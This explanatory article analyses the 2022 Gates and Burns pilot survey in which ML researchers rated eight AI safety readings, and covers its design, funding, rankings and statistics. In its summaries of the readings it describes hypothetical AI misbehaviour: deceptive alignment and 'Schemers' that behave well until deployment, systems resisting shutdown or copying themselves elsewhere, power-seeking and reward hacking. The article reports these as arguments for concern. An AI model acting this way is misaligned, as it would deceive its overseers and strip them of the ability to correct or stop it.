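# The Gates and Burns survey of how machine learning researchers rated AI safety readings

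## Who was asked, what they read and how they rated it

In late 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns paid about 28 people who publish machine learning research to read and rate eight introductions to AI safety. The participants preferred technical material that machine learning researchers had written for their peers. Their two least favorite pieces argued directly that AI could cause a catastrophe. Gates and Burns published these results on 28 December 2022 in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. They called the survey a small pilot.

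AI safety here means research and argument aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems, especially future systems more capable than today's. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. Some people in the field think that a very capable system pursuing the wrong thing would pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In 2022, many of those people and much of their funding came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. People in these circles call bringing others into AI safety research "field-building". Gates and Burns meant their survey to be field-building as well as research, which helps explain several features of its design.

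### Why machine learning researchers

Very few people worked on AI safety. In *Introducing the AI Risk Mitigation Fund*, the ARM Fund, a grantmaker founded after the survey, counted at least tens of thousands of researchers advancing AI capabilities and fewer than a thousand working specifically on safety and related policy questions. Anyone hoping to narrow that gap quickly would look first at people who already had the technical skills.

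Gates made a more specific argument in *Announcing the AI Safety Field Building Hub* (July 2022). Gates wrote that programmes already existed for students and newcomers, but hardly anyone was recruiting at doctoral level and above. Established researchers are also harder to move. A student can switch topics easily, but a researcher with a career in progress needs jobs, prestige and publication venues in the new field. Gates therefore wanted some very talented individuals to take up alignment research, and the wider AI research community to become friendlier to the subject, so that working on it would no longer be a professional sacrifice. A reading could serve the second aim without doing much for the first, since it is easier to persuade researchers to think well of a field than to join it.

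In early 2022 Gates had interviewed 97 AI researchers, and only 41% of them had heard of alignment in any capacity. The rest may still have thought AI could be dangerous. When AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, surveyed machine learning researchers that same year, the median respondent put a 5% probability on the long-run effect of advanced AI being "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". According to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, 48% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance, and 25% gave it no chance. An introductory text would therefore reach many people who did not know the vocabulary, some of whom already took the danger seriously and some of whom dismissed it.

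Gates also thought that clumsy outreach could do more damage among researchers than among undergraduates, and noted that the two cultures differ a lot. That risk is a reason to test materials on a few dozen people before sending them to thousands.

### The authors and their funding

Gates, a cognitive scientist who studied AI researchers, was then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Center for International Security and Cooperation. According to their Stanford University biographical page, *Vael Gates*, they earned a doctorate in neuroscience at Berkeley in 2021, where they worked on computational models of how people collaborate.

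Burns was a second-year doctoral student in machine learning at Berkeley, working with Jacob Steinhardt and Dan Klein. Three weeks before the survey results appeared, he had posted *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), a paper about identifying the knowledge inside a language model, as distinct from its output, without a set of correct answers. ICLR, one of the three conferences from which the survey drew its participants, accepted the paper for 2023. Burns joined Anthropic in December 2024 and in 2026 briefly directed CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cited a Washington Post report that the White House had removed him over the Anthropic job.

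Gates and Burns each had a personal tie to the readings. One of the eight was a talk by Gates, and another was a series of blog posts by Steinhardt.

The survey belonged to the AI Safety Field Building Hub, a short-lived organisation that Gates announced on 28 July 2022. The Hub was meant to offer projects, mentorship and pay to people who wanted to do field-building, as other programmes did for people who wanted to do safety research. Gates listed a project already under way that sent AI researchers arguments about AI to review and criticise, a description that fits the survey.

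Most of the Hub's money came from the FTX Future Fund, which launched in late February 2022 to make grants and investments that would improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund, financed mainly by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave away $132 million in its first four months. In November 2022 FTX filed for bankruptcy and the fund's whole team resigned, according to Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund*. Gates stopped hiring on 12 November, citing "the new funding situation", and used the remaining money to finish existing projects.

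By the start of February 2023 the Hub was closing. In *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub* (2023), Gates thanked not only the Future Fund but also Stanford, two anonymous donors and the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grantmaker, for funding. Gates did not break the sums down by project. The larger survey that the pilot was meant to prepare for did not take place under the Hub.

### Who took part

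Gates and Burns invited a random selection of researchers who had papers accepted in 2021 at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, three leading machine learning conferences. This is a sensible way to reach active researchers, including those with no prior interest in safety. However, the researchers chose whether to accept, and the post gives no response rate.

Invitations to Gates's earlier interviews went to authors from NeurIPS and ICML, offered payment for their time, as is usual in academia, and did not mention AI safety. Gates recalled a response rate usually below 5%, which tilted the sample towards friendly, sociable people who liked discussing their work, wanted to help or wanted the money, and had time to spare. At that rate, the pilot would have needed at least 560 invitations to get 28 completed surveys. Gates later said in the comments that the pilot had not gone out to that many people, so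 uptake may have been better. Still, the task took about five hours, so busy or hostile researchers were probably less likely to sign up than curious ones.

Twenty-eight people finished the survey. Most readings have 28 ratings and a few have 29 or 30, probably because a couple of participants began and dropped out. In the retrospective, Gates gives some results out of 28 and then, more tentatively, out of 30. Gates mentions in the comments that participants were rating the readings of someone "who had not yet paid them", so payment came after the work.

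The same participants rated all eight readings. Gates confirmed this when a reader of the post asked whether each text had gone to a separate group, which would have required about 240 researchers. Using one group helps with so small a sample because a participant who gives generous or stingy marks tends to do so for every reading, so the readings can still be compared. The drawback is that participants had already read the earlier texts when they rated the later ones.

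### What they read, in what order

Gates and Burns fixed the order and gave each section an allotted time:

| Section | Reading | Part assigned | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise overview | Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" (2014); Sam Bowman, "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" (2022) | Both pieces | 30 together |
| Ways of thinking about future AI | Jacob Steinhardt, "More is Different for AI" (2022) | Introduction and first three posts | 30 |
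| A fuller argument for serious risk | Joe Carlsmith, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" (2021) | First 37 minutes of a talk | 30 |
| How deep learning models could become misaligned | Ajeya Cotra, "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" (2021) | Essay, with one background section optional | 30 |
| Research directions | Paul Christiano, "Current work in AI Alignment" (2019) | Talk | 30 |
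| What ML researchers think | Vael Gates, "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" (2022) | First 48 minutes of a talk | 45 |
| Common misconceptions | John Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment" (2021) | Whole post | 15 |

Russell and Steinhardt are computer scientists at Berkeley, and Bowman worked on language models at New York University. Schulman co-founded OpenAI, where Christiano had earlier led work on alignment. Carlsmith, a philosopher, and Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the effective altruism movement. Participants could see these names as they read.

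The allotted times add up to three and a half of the five hours. Carlsmith's talk lasted 37 minutes but was allotted 30, and Gates's lasted 48 but was allotted 45. Participants could read transcripts of the three talks instead of watching them, and Gates assumed that most of those who watched played the video faster than normal speed. There were no viewing statistics to confirm this or to show how closely people followed each talk. The rating questions were part of a larger survey, and Gates described the December post as a partial write-up of it.

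The eight readings in the table seem to be ordered like a short course. They start with two brief overviews, followed by the case for danger, the technical reasons behind it, existing research, colleagues' opinions and answers to objections. Someone who only wanted to test the texts would more likely have shuffled them for each participant, but Gates had other purposes too. In the retrospective, they say they like surveys because surveys scale and introduce the ideas to researchers who haven't encountered them. In the comments, they conceded that a survey designed to give the EA community as much new information as possible "would have looked different".

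Participants also received a ninth document, without rating questions, and were to read its first three pages. Kelsey Theriault wrote it on commission for the project, summarizing forecasts about when very capable AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. The post dates the document to September 2022, while the retrospective dates it to October.

### How Gates and Burns chose the readings

Gates and Burns started from a long list and cut it down by judgement. Gates said they relied on the shared intuitions of effective altruists, ML researchers and field-builders about what works, and on practical limits, mainly length. They included Carlsmith's argument as a recorded talk because his long written report would have taken up much of the five hours. The original plan had included more readings. Timing may have excluded at least one strong candidate, Richard Ngo's essay "The alignment problem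 from a deep learning perspective", which was written for an ML audience. Gates thought, without being sure, that its revised version had come out a little late in the survey's development.

Gates and Burns wrote that they had chosen relatively short materials "disproportionally aimed at ML researchers" and had added some of other kinds as an experiment. In a footnote they said they had expected the first kind to be better received. Their main finding matched that expectation, and Gates told a commenter that the results were probably not very surprising to people in the field. The finding also rests on a few hand-picked examples of each kind. If Carlsmith's talk did badly, the cause could be its philosophical style or something else about that particular talk, and the set has too few similar items for the ratings to easily separate the two.

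### The three questions

Participants answered three questions about each reading on a Likert scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as the neutral point.

The first question was "Overall, how much did you like this content?", with answers from 1 ("I hated it") to 7 ("I loved it"). The second asked how much the participant agreed with the content, from "Strongly disagree" to "Strongly agree". The third asked how informative it was, from "Extremely noninformative" to "Extremely informative".

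A researcher's ratings for informativeness and agreement can differ. They might find a text highly informative because it clearly set out a view they reject, or agree with every line of a text that taught them nothing. The agreement question also covers the content as a whole, so a participant who accepted a text's account of how neural networks behave but rejected its forecast of disaster had to give one rating for both.

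Participants also wrote comments on the readings, which Gates and Burns anonymised and published next to the scores. One forum reader said the written material came to 60 pages. Gates and Burns combined the three ratings for each reading to produce an overall ranking, and also ranked the readings separately on each question.

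## Which readings were liked, and what the researchers objected to

On all three questions, Jacob Steinhardt's blog series came first and Joe Carlsmith's talk came last or joint last. Gates and Burns published these results in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* as rough rankings with several ties. In the table, "3=" means joint third.

| Reading | Overall | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
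|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, "More is Different for AI" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gates, "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" | 2= | 2 | 2= | 2 |
| Bowman, "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" | 2= | 3= | 2= | 3 |
| Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment" | 4= | 3= | 2= | 4= |
| Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | 4= | 3= | 2= | 4= |
| Christiano, "Current work in AI Alignment" | 6 | 6= | not published | 4= |
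| Cotra, "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" | 7 | 6= | 6= | 4= |
| Carlsmith, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" | 8 | 8 | 6= | 8 |

The published ranking for agreement omits Christiano's talk. Cotra and Carlsmith tied for last among the seven readings it lists. Gates and Burns did not explain the omission.

The post gives only rankings, but its comments give average liking scores of 5.7 for Steinhardt and 5.4 for Gates, from 29 ratings each. Both are well above the neutral 4. Each average has a standard error of 0.2, roughly how much it would vary between samples of this size, so the gap between the top two could easily be chance. The rankings don't show how far behind Carlsmith's talk was, or whether its average fell below neutral. Gates and Burns wrote only that participants "tended not to like" his talk and Cotra's essay.

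Participants liked Cotra's essay less than the pieces by Schulman and Russell and agreed with it less, but found it about as informative. They rated Carlsmith's talk lower than Schulman's and Russell's pieces on all three counts.

### Steinhardt's Engineering and Philosophy

Steinhardt opens his series with two ways of thinking about the dangers of future AI systems. People who take what he calls the Engineering approach start from existing or past systems and look for problems that are already serious, or that are minor now but likely to get worse. People who take the Philosophy approach think about very advanced systems in the abstract, and are willing to use thought experiments that would be implausible for any current system. The best known is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an AI that is asked to make paperclips and turns the whole planet into paperclip factories.

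Engineering and Philosophy people both worry about AI systems with the wrong objectives. An Engineering person might cite Facebook's recommender system as evidence, while a Philosophy person relies on conceptual arguments and is more likely to think humanity's survival is at stake. In Steinhardt's experience, committed Engineering people find Philosophy confused and ungrounded, and committed Philosophy people think most Engineering work has little to do with long-term safety. He put the typical ML researcher's sympathy for Philosophy at about 0%.

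Steinhardt started out mostly on the Engineering side. He came to believe that ML researchers significantly underrate Philosophy, and that people on the Philosophy side still underrate data. He told a commenter that the default in machine learning was to rely on about 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy when making predictions, and that he would recommend something closer to an even split.

The three posts that participants read after this introduction make the case in stages. Steinhardt begins with the history of his own field. He takes his title from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that a large enough change in quantity can produce a change in kind. Neural networks, for instance, did worse than simpler methods until researchers had enough data and computing power, and then did far better. GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a few examples, although nobody had trained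 it specifically to do so. In "grokking", small networks learned their training examples perfectly after 1,000 steps but began to generalise to new ones only after about 100,000. Steinhardt argues that breaks in trends are themselves a trend, in reply to engineering people who like to predict the future by extending trends.

In the next post, *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor* (2022), Steinhardt compares three starting points for predicting future systems: current ML systems, humans, and an imaginary perfect optimiser. He values the optimiser because it leads to different predictions from the other two. He also thinks thought experiments tend to get the details wrong. Early ones featured a single AI far more powerful than any other technology, while he expected many systems with a continuous range of abilities.

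The last assigned post, Steinhardt (2022), *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes*, works through a thought experiment called deceptive alignment. Suppose designers train a model with one reward function, but the model is trying to maximise a different one and can plan far ahead. If it acts on its own objective during training, the training process will change it. Its best plan is therefore to do what the designers reward until it is deployed, and only then to pursue its own objective.

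Steinhardt says he first found this argument "pretty crazy and implausible". He still doubts it as written, because it isn't clear why a model would come to maximise a reward function at all, and because complicated stories about the future are almost always wrong. But he thinks something loosely similar could happen, and he names research that might help, including interpreting the internal representations of neural networks.

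One commenter on the LessWrong version of the survey post wrote that Steinhardt "barely mentions alignment" and makes no explicit claim about existential risk. The first remark understates how much he discusses alignment, since his deceptive alignment post is about a model with the wrong objective. The second is close to right, because he mentions a threat to humanity's existence mainly as something that Philosophy people believe. The participants' favourite reading was therefore mild about catastrophe, but it also defended philosophical argument and ended with a long thought experiment. Steinhardt spent two posts preparing ML researchers for it with examples they already knew.

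### Gates, Bowman, Schulman and Russell

Gates (2022), in *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI*, was far more direct. Gates spent the first 23 minutes of this talk for computer science researchers arguing that advanced AI could cause human extinction. To illustrate the alignment problem, they described a boat-racing game in which an AI rewarded for scoring points steered its boat in circles to collect them instead of finishing the race. Gates then argued that a capable system would have a reason to avoid being switched off whatever its goal, because it could not achieve that goal once it was off. If so, people might get only one chance to give such a system the right goal.

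The rest of the assigned part covered interim results from 86 of Gates's interviews with AI researchers. Many interviewees accepted that highly intelligent systems might fail to do exactly what their designers intended, partly because they saw similar problems in current systems. They were less willing to accept that a system would resist being shut down. Some said people could physically stop it, and Gates answered that a system as intelligent as a human might expect this and copy itself elsewhere. This reading therefore gave survey participants their peers' objections alongside the argument, which few of the other readings did.

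Sam Bowman wrote his essay for colleagues in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language, while setting up an alignment research group at New York University. He argued that language models were improving fast and somewhat by accident, and that another decade or so of progress could bring human-like behaviour on most aspects of language use, reasoning and planning. Governments could then afford the equivalent of an intelligence agent for every citizen. Systems might also escape control, Bowman wrote, because almost any goal, pursued hard enough, gives a system reason to acquire resources and prevent its own shutdown, "by deception or force if needed".

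He called the downside "potentially catastrophic", but he asked readers to take the concern seriously without joining a movement. He imagined readers asking whether he was really just talking about effective altruism, and answered "a little, but not really". He closed by suggesting research that an NLP group could start on, such as testing whether a model's stated reasoning matches what it does.

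*Frequent arguments about alignment* (Schulman, 2021) is a dialogue between a Skeptic and an Advocate, based mostly on Schulman's conversations with ML people who did not specialise in safety. Schulman led a team at OpenAI that worked on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The Skeptic asks whether better models will solve alignment automatically, whether alignment research differs from ordinary work on useful products, and whether it is too early to start.

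On the first question, the Skeptic suggests that a powerful language model will already understand human wellbeing, so users need only ask it to play a wise adviser. The Advocate replies that a model trained to imitate internet text will repeat people's mistakes even if it knows enough to avoid them. Developers therefore need to train it further, and a smarter model will be better at exploiting flaws in the rewards used in that training. Schulman mostly sides with the Advocate but gives the Skeptic some good points. On the risk of catastrophe, he says only that the consequences "could be severe" if the necessary advances do not arrive in time.

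Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, wrote the oldest of the readings, *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), in reply to Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* on the website Edge. The title alludes to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the prospect of atomic power as "moonshine" in September 1933, the day before Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction that would make it possible.

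Russell's main argument about AI has a simple mathematical form. When a system's objective depends on only *k* of the *n* variables it controls, the system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values as it optimises. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be terrible. For example, a car designed only to minimise journey time may drive in a way that makes its passengers uncomfortable. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." He thought a capable enough system could do irreversible harm to humanity, but he based that conclusion on a problem familiar to anyone who has worked on optimisation.

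### Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith

Paul Christiano's talk finished sixth, which was surprising given his reputation. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay sceptical of his later research, describes him as "the single most respected alignment researcher in most circles". In the talk, given at an effective altruism conference in 2019, he divided the work of making AI go well into smaller problems, separating getting a system to try to do what its operators want from making it competent at doing so. He also discussed the "alignment tax", the extra cost or loss of performance that developers must accept to get an aligned system. Researchers can try to reduce the tax, and others can try to make sure that developers accept it. Christiano spent little time arguing that a catastrophe was likely, because his audience already took the problem seriously.

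*Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) centers on an analogy between training a powerful model and hiring. The people training the model are like an eight-year-old who has inherited a huge company and must hire an adult to run it. Some candidates are Saints, who really want to help. Others are Sycophants, who will do whatever pleases the child in the short term, or Schemers, who want the job for their own purposes. All of them will behave well in a trial, so the child may not be able to tell them apart and could grow up penniless and powerless.

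Cotra then explained in more technical terms how deep learning might produce a Sycophant or a Schemer, and discussed how dangerous that would be. Her argument overlaps heavily with Steinhardt's third post, since a Schemer is a deceptively aligned model. She presented it through a story about a child, whereas Steinhardt started from a formal description of training and listed his doubts.

Carlsmith argued throughout his talk that AI poses an existential risk, a case he had set out at length in a 2021 report. In the report, he argued that it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act strategically, and that people will have strong incentives to build them. He expected it to be harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use. Some deployed systems would then seek power, he argued, and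 might succeed to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which would be an existential catastrophe. He multiplied his probabilities for each step to estimate about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070, and later raised the estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith's first estimate matched the median in AI Impacts' 2022 survey of ML researchers, although those researchers were answering a different question. An extreme forecast is therefore unlikely to fully explain why his talk came last. His method may have mattered more, since he asked participants to follow a chain of abstract premises about systems that did not exist, an approach Steinhardt calls Philosophy.

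### The written criticisms

Gates and Burns found five recurring criticisms in the participants' comments. Participants wanted to hear from AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches, as well as a focus on existential risk or an emphasis on fears. They wanted authors to be "realistic" and not "speculative", and they wanted empirical evidence. Gates and Burns do not say in the post how many people made each criticism or which readings the participants had in mind.

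The complaints about philosophy, speculation and missing evidence are close to what Steinhardt said an Engineering person would object to, which supports his description of the field. However, participants read his series immediately before Carlsmith's talk and Cotra's essay, so some may have picked up the word "philosophical" from him. They would probably have reacted similarly anyway, but perhaps not in the same terms.

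One LessWrong commenter suspected that the researchers' comments were largely about status, and that people find a claim deep when it comes from a respected colleague but speculative when it comes from a stranger. The commenter proposed testing this by showing researchers the same texts with the authors' names swapped, so that a well-known ML researcher appeared to have written Cotra's essay. Gates agreed that perceived expertise mattered and thought the survey supported this, but doubted that they would have the money, time or access to researchers to run the test. The status explanation fits poorly with the ratings of Gates's own talk, which participants put near the top even though they knew its author was not an AI researcher.

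Another commenter concluded that the researchers objected to the content of the arguments, not just their presentation, and liked safety readings that left out the central safety concerns. Steinhardt's and Schulman's readings fit this explanation fairly well, but Bowman's, which came joint second, does not. Bowman made the same basic argument as Carlsmith, that systems with almost any goal may seek power and resist shutdown. He made it briefly, after describing the progress of models his readers worked on, and then discussed what they could do about it.

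A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum skimmed the participants' comments and noticed that many participants seemed to know the basic ideas about AI safety already and to reject them, for reasons they did not fully explain. The reader thought it risky to assume that the arguments were correct and needed only better framing. Gates pointed to their talk, which included results from interviews where researchers had explained their disagreements at more length. A comment such as "too speculative" may be a matter of taste, or it may mean that the author has not justified a premise.

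### How well the summary fits the rankings

Gates and Burns wrote in their summary that participants preferred materials aimed at an ML audience, which tended to be written by ML researchers and to be more technical and less philosophical. These features often occur together, but the exceptions help to distinguish their effects.

Christiano's talk came sixth, so having a technical author and a technical subject was not enough to rank near the top. The reading list in Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Vael Gates* (2022) puts a Christiano talk on the alignment landscape, apparently the same one, under "technical readings". Gates's talk was less technical and did much better. Gates called its result surprising, "given not an AI researcher", and thought the talk's content explained it.

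None of the eight readings was a technical research paper, so the survey gives little evidence of how participants would have received one. A commenter on LessWrong suggested *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, in which Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt (2021) described four problems they considered ready for research, including making systems robust and monitoring them for hazards.

The intended audience fits the rankings better. Steinhardt, Gates and Bowman all addressed ML or computer science researchers, and took the top three places. Christiano spoke to effective altruists, and Cotra wrote for general readers of a blog. Schulman is a partial exception. He wanted to prepare people already working on alignment for objections, but he took those objections from ML researchers, so participants could find their own doubts in the Skeptic's lines. Russell, like Cotra, wrote for a general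 audience, but ranked above Christiano.

The pieces by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith took the bottom three places. Gates and Burns thought all three were great and noted that they were popular with effective altruists, at least anecdotally.

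## Whether the ratings measure persuasion

Gates and Burns asked in their title which materials researchers find "compelling", but someone can like a reading, agree with it and find it informative without changing their mind.

Several commenters noticed the gap between how highly researchers rated a reading and whether it persuaded them. SoerenMind wrote that an article unrelated to AI risk could have won, and added that Steinhardt's winning series covers AI risk only briefly, mostly in part of its last post.

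Texts that don't change readers' views may even score higher on the agreement question. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. They will probably agree with a text that defends that estimate, without changing their mind. A text that argues for 50% might raise their estimate to 10% and still get a low rating, because they reject most of it.

Communication researchers have a similar problem when they test persuasive messages such as anti-smoking adverts. They often ask people which of two messages seems more persuasive and use that one. Across 151 pairs of messages, the higher-rated message was more effective in only 58% of cases, which is not significantly better than chance. Some researchers defend the method because smokers who rate an advert highly are more likely to try to quit later, but those smokers may have been closer to quitting before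 they saw it. Similarly, a machine learning researcher who loved Steinhardt's series may already have been sympathetic to its arguments.

Thomas Kwa, the LessWrong commenter who said Steinhardt barely mentions alignment, guessed that a typical researcher would read the series and carry on with their career unaffected. He thought someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment is a real subfield and hear the basic arguments for catastrophe. Kwa had spent only ten minutes skipping through the video and said all of this might be wrong.

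Another commenter, LawrenceC, proposed replacing the agreement question with "how much did this change your mind?" Gates agreed that the readings differed in content as well as presentation, and that the post had not highlighted this. Gates thought it was important to know what researchers believe after reading different kinds of material. They said they had no data on this and could think of alternatives to Kwa's guesses.

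If Steinhardt and Carlsmith defend different claims, participants may have rated Steinhardt higher because they preferred his claims. A writer who presented Carlsmith's conclusion in Steinhardt's style might then get no higher ratings than Carlsmith did.

LawrenceC's question would have been easy to add, but participants would have had to judge their own change of mind. Asking about the same belief before and after is better. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) did this with 89 people at a Harvard book talk, but had no control group. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) combined this method with random assignment and a control text, and found no significant change in experts' beliefs, even though they received an excerpt from Russell's essay well.

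A questionnaire can also come too early to measure persuasion. One commenter suggested that an uncontroversial text might get researchers thinking about alignment and make them more receptive to arguments about existential risk a few months or a year later. In *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub*, Gates reports checking for lasting effects in their earlier interview project by emailing 86 of the 97 interviewees five to six months afterwards. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to take new actions in their work. Gates did not ask which way their beliefs had moved, so some of the 42 may have become more sceptical. Gates reported no such follow-up for the pilot.

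### Visible names and Gates's own talk

In a comment, Daniel Kokotajlo proposed swapping the authors' names. Gates agreed that status matters, relying partly on the survey and partly on other evidence, including Marius Hobbhahn's account of talking to more than 100 academics about AI safety. The survey adds little evidence on this point, because every participant saw the real names.

An author's reputation may have affected the ratings, which matters more for some uses of the results than for others. Someone choosing which of the eight readings to email to a colleague can use the ratings as they are, because the colleague will also see the author's name. But someone writing a new introduction to AI safety needs to know whether Steinhardt was rated highly because of his arguments or because he is a Berkeley professor of machine learning.

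Participants may also have rated Gates's own talk more favorably to please the person who was going to pay them. When a reader asked about this, Gates said that participants probably knew who had made the talk, since Gates's name appeared throughout the survey and they had been emailing Gates. Long before they reached the talk, participants could have inferred that Gates and Burns supported AI safety work.

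Gates doubted that this had changed the results much. Participants "generally seemed pretty happy to be critical" in their written comments, and their comments on Gates's talk seemed to be about its content. Gates had only skimmed those comments and invited correction.

This reply is more convincing about the survey as a whole than about Gates's talk. If participants had given high marks to please the organisers, they would probably have rated Carlsmith and Cotra more highly. But criticising someone else's work to Gates is easier than criticising Gates's own, and the only evidence Gates offered on that point was their quick reading of the comments. A neutral organiser could have collected the ratings, or Gates could have left the talk out of the ranking.

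### The fixed order

One reader expected people new to AI safety to react differently depending on what they read first. Someone who began with Carlsmith's talk might rate it and everything after it differently from someone who finished with it. Gates replied by listing the fixed order of the readings.

Order alone does not explain the ranking. Carlsmith's talk came third of the seven sections and scored worst, while Gates's came sixth and scored second best. If participants had simply become less generous as they tired, Gates and Schulman should have done badly, and if they had warmed to the subject, Russell and Bowman should have, since they came first.

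The three lowest-rated readings came one after another, in the third, fourth and fifth sections, so participants losing patience halfway through a five-hour task could have lowered the ratings of all three. These readings also came straight after Steinhardt, the reading participants liked best, and participants may have judged them against it. Cotra was at a further disadvantage because Steinhardt had just explained deceptive alignment, which is close to her main point. That should have lowered her score for informativeness more than her other scores, yet she did relatively well on that question.

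Gates and Burns could have dealt with most of this by giving each participant the readings in a different random order, but the survey would then have worked less well as a short course.

### Whether the gaps are larger than chance

A commenter on *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* tested whether participants really liked Steinhardt's series more than Gates's talk. The commenter combined the two standard errors of 0.2 and divided the gap of 0.3 points by the result:

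√(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.283

t = 0.3 / 0.283 = 1.06

This gives a p-value of 0.29, meaning that if machine learning researchers in general liked the two readings equally, samples of this size would produce a gap at least this large about 29% of the time.

The calculation treats the two sets of ratings as if they came from separate groups, but the same people rated both readings. A paired test subtracts each person's rating of one reading from their rating of the other, so that generous and harsh markers matter less. The result depends on the correlation between the two sets of ratings, which nobody in the discussion calculated. If it was 0.5, the standard error of the gap becomes:

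√(0.2² + 0.2² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.2

The value of t then rises to 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5, and p falls to about 0.15. That is stronger evidence than the commenter found, but it still doesn't meet the usual 5% threshold. The correlation would have to be above about 0.73 for the gap to meet that threshold. These figures are rough because the commenter started from rounded averages, so a gap of 0.3 could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4.

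The commenter noted that comparing Steinhardt with lower-scoring authors would give smaller p-values. If the other ratings varied about as much as these, and the correlation was again 0.5, a gap of about 0.4 points on the seven-point scale would be significant at the 5% level in a single test.

However, eight readings make 28 possible pairs. Even if researchers in general liked all eight equally, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce an average of 1.4 significant differences by chance. Across all three questions, it would produce about four from 84 comparisons. One simple correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 28 pairs would need a p-value below 0.0018. On the same assumptions, that requires a gap of about 0.7 points. Steinhardt's lead over Carlsmith may well be that large, but his lead over Gates is smaller.

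Gates told the commenter that they had considered an analysis of variance (ANOVA), which tests for differences among several averages at once. They did not know how to handle three ratings from each person for each reading, so they published summary statistics instead. The commenter suggested averaging the three ratings and then repeating the t-test for different pairs.

Averaging would solve Gates's problem, but repeating the commenter's test would still wrongly treat the ratings as if they came from separate groups, and would add the problem of multiple comparisons. A repeated-measures ANOVA is a better start, because it compares all eight readings within each participant in a single test. Gates and Burns published the raw scores, so anyone can run this analysis.

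### Why eight readings cannot explain the ranking

Surveying more participants would have made each reading's average more precise, but it would have done little to explain why some readings did better than others, because that requires comparing readings, and there were only eight.

The eight readings differ in author, audience, topic, format and length. Even with only two options for each feature, there would be 32 possible combinations, and eight readings can cover at most a quarter of them. Some features also occurred together. Cotra and Carlsmith both worked at Open Philanthropy, neither was a machine learning researcher, and both argued directly that AI could be very dangerous, so participants could have marked them down for any of these reasons. Bowman and Carlsmith make much the same argument, but their readings differ in audience, format and length, so comparing them does not isolate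 what helped Bowman.

To find out, researchers would need to change one feature at a time. Kokotajlo's proposal does this for the author's name. Someone could also randomly assign half the participants to watch Carlsmith's talk and half to read the transcript. In the pilot, participants chose for themselves, and people who prefer transcripts may differ in other ways from people who prefer videos. Researchers could also test many readings of each kind, so that the quirks of any single text matter less.

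### Interest and annoyance after the survey

The pilot's closest measure of persuasion is a short tally in the retrospective. After the survey, 2 of the 28 participants seemed "actively aggravated" with AI alignment and 8 seemed interested, 2 of them highly and 6 "pretty interested". The other 18, nearly two thirds, were in neither group. Gates wrote that the ratio was "not great" and that they would want better numbers before going further.

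With only 28 people, the true rates could be very different from the pilot's. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 24% for the 2 out of 28 who were aggravated, and from about 13% to 49% for the 8 out of 28 who were interested. If Gates had surveyed 1,000 similar researchers, the pilot's rates would imply about 70 aggravated people and 290 interested ones. But the interval for the aggravated group runs from about 9 people to 235, a wide range for an organiser worried about alienating the field.

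Gates also gave tentative counts out of 30, with 3 people aggravated and still only 2 highly interested. If the two extra people were participants who dropped out, one of them seems to have been annoyed. One case is too few to estimate a rate, but it is a reason to suspect that counting only people who finished the five-hour survey leaves out some of those the survey irritated.

These were the organisers' impressions. Gates wrote that participants "seemed" interested or aggravated, without explaining the basis for sorting them. An organiser who hopes to interest people in alignment may mistake a polite comment for interest. Gates also gave no baseline, so even if the impressions were accurate, some of the eight may have been just as interested before they started. There was no control group of similar researchers who had read something else or nothing.

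Gates had a more demanding measure in mind, which was how many people become interested enough to do alignment research who otherwise would not have. Gates said they had not done a formal impact assessment for the Hub, and joked that they were "basically too lazy to do one or figure out how".

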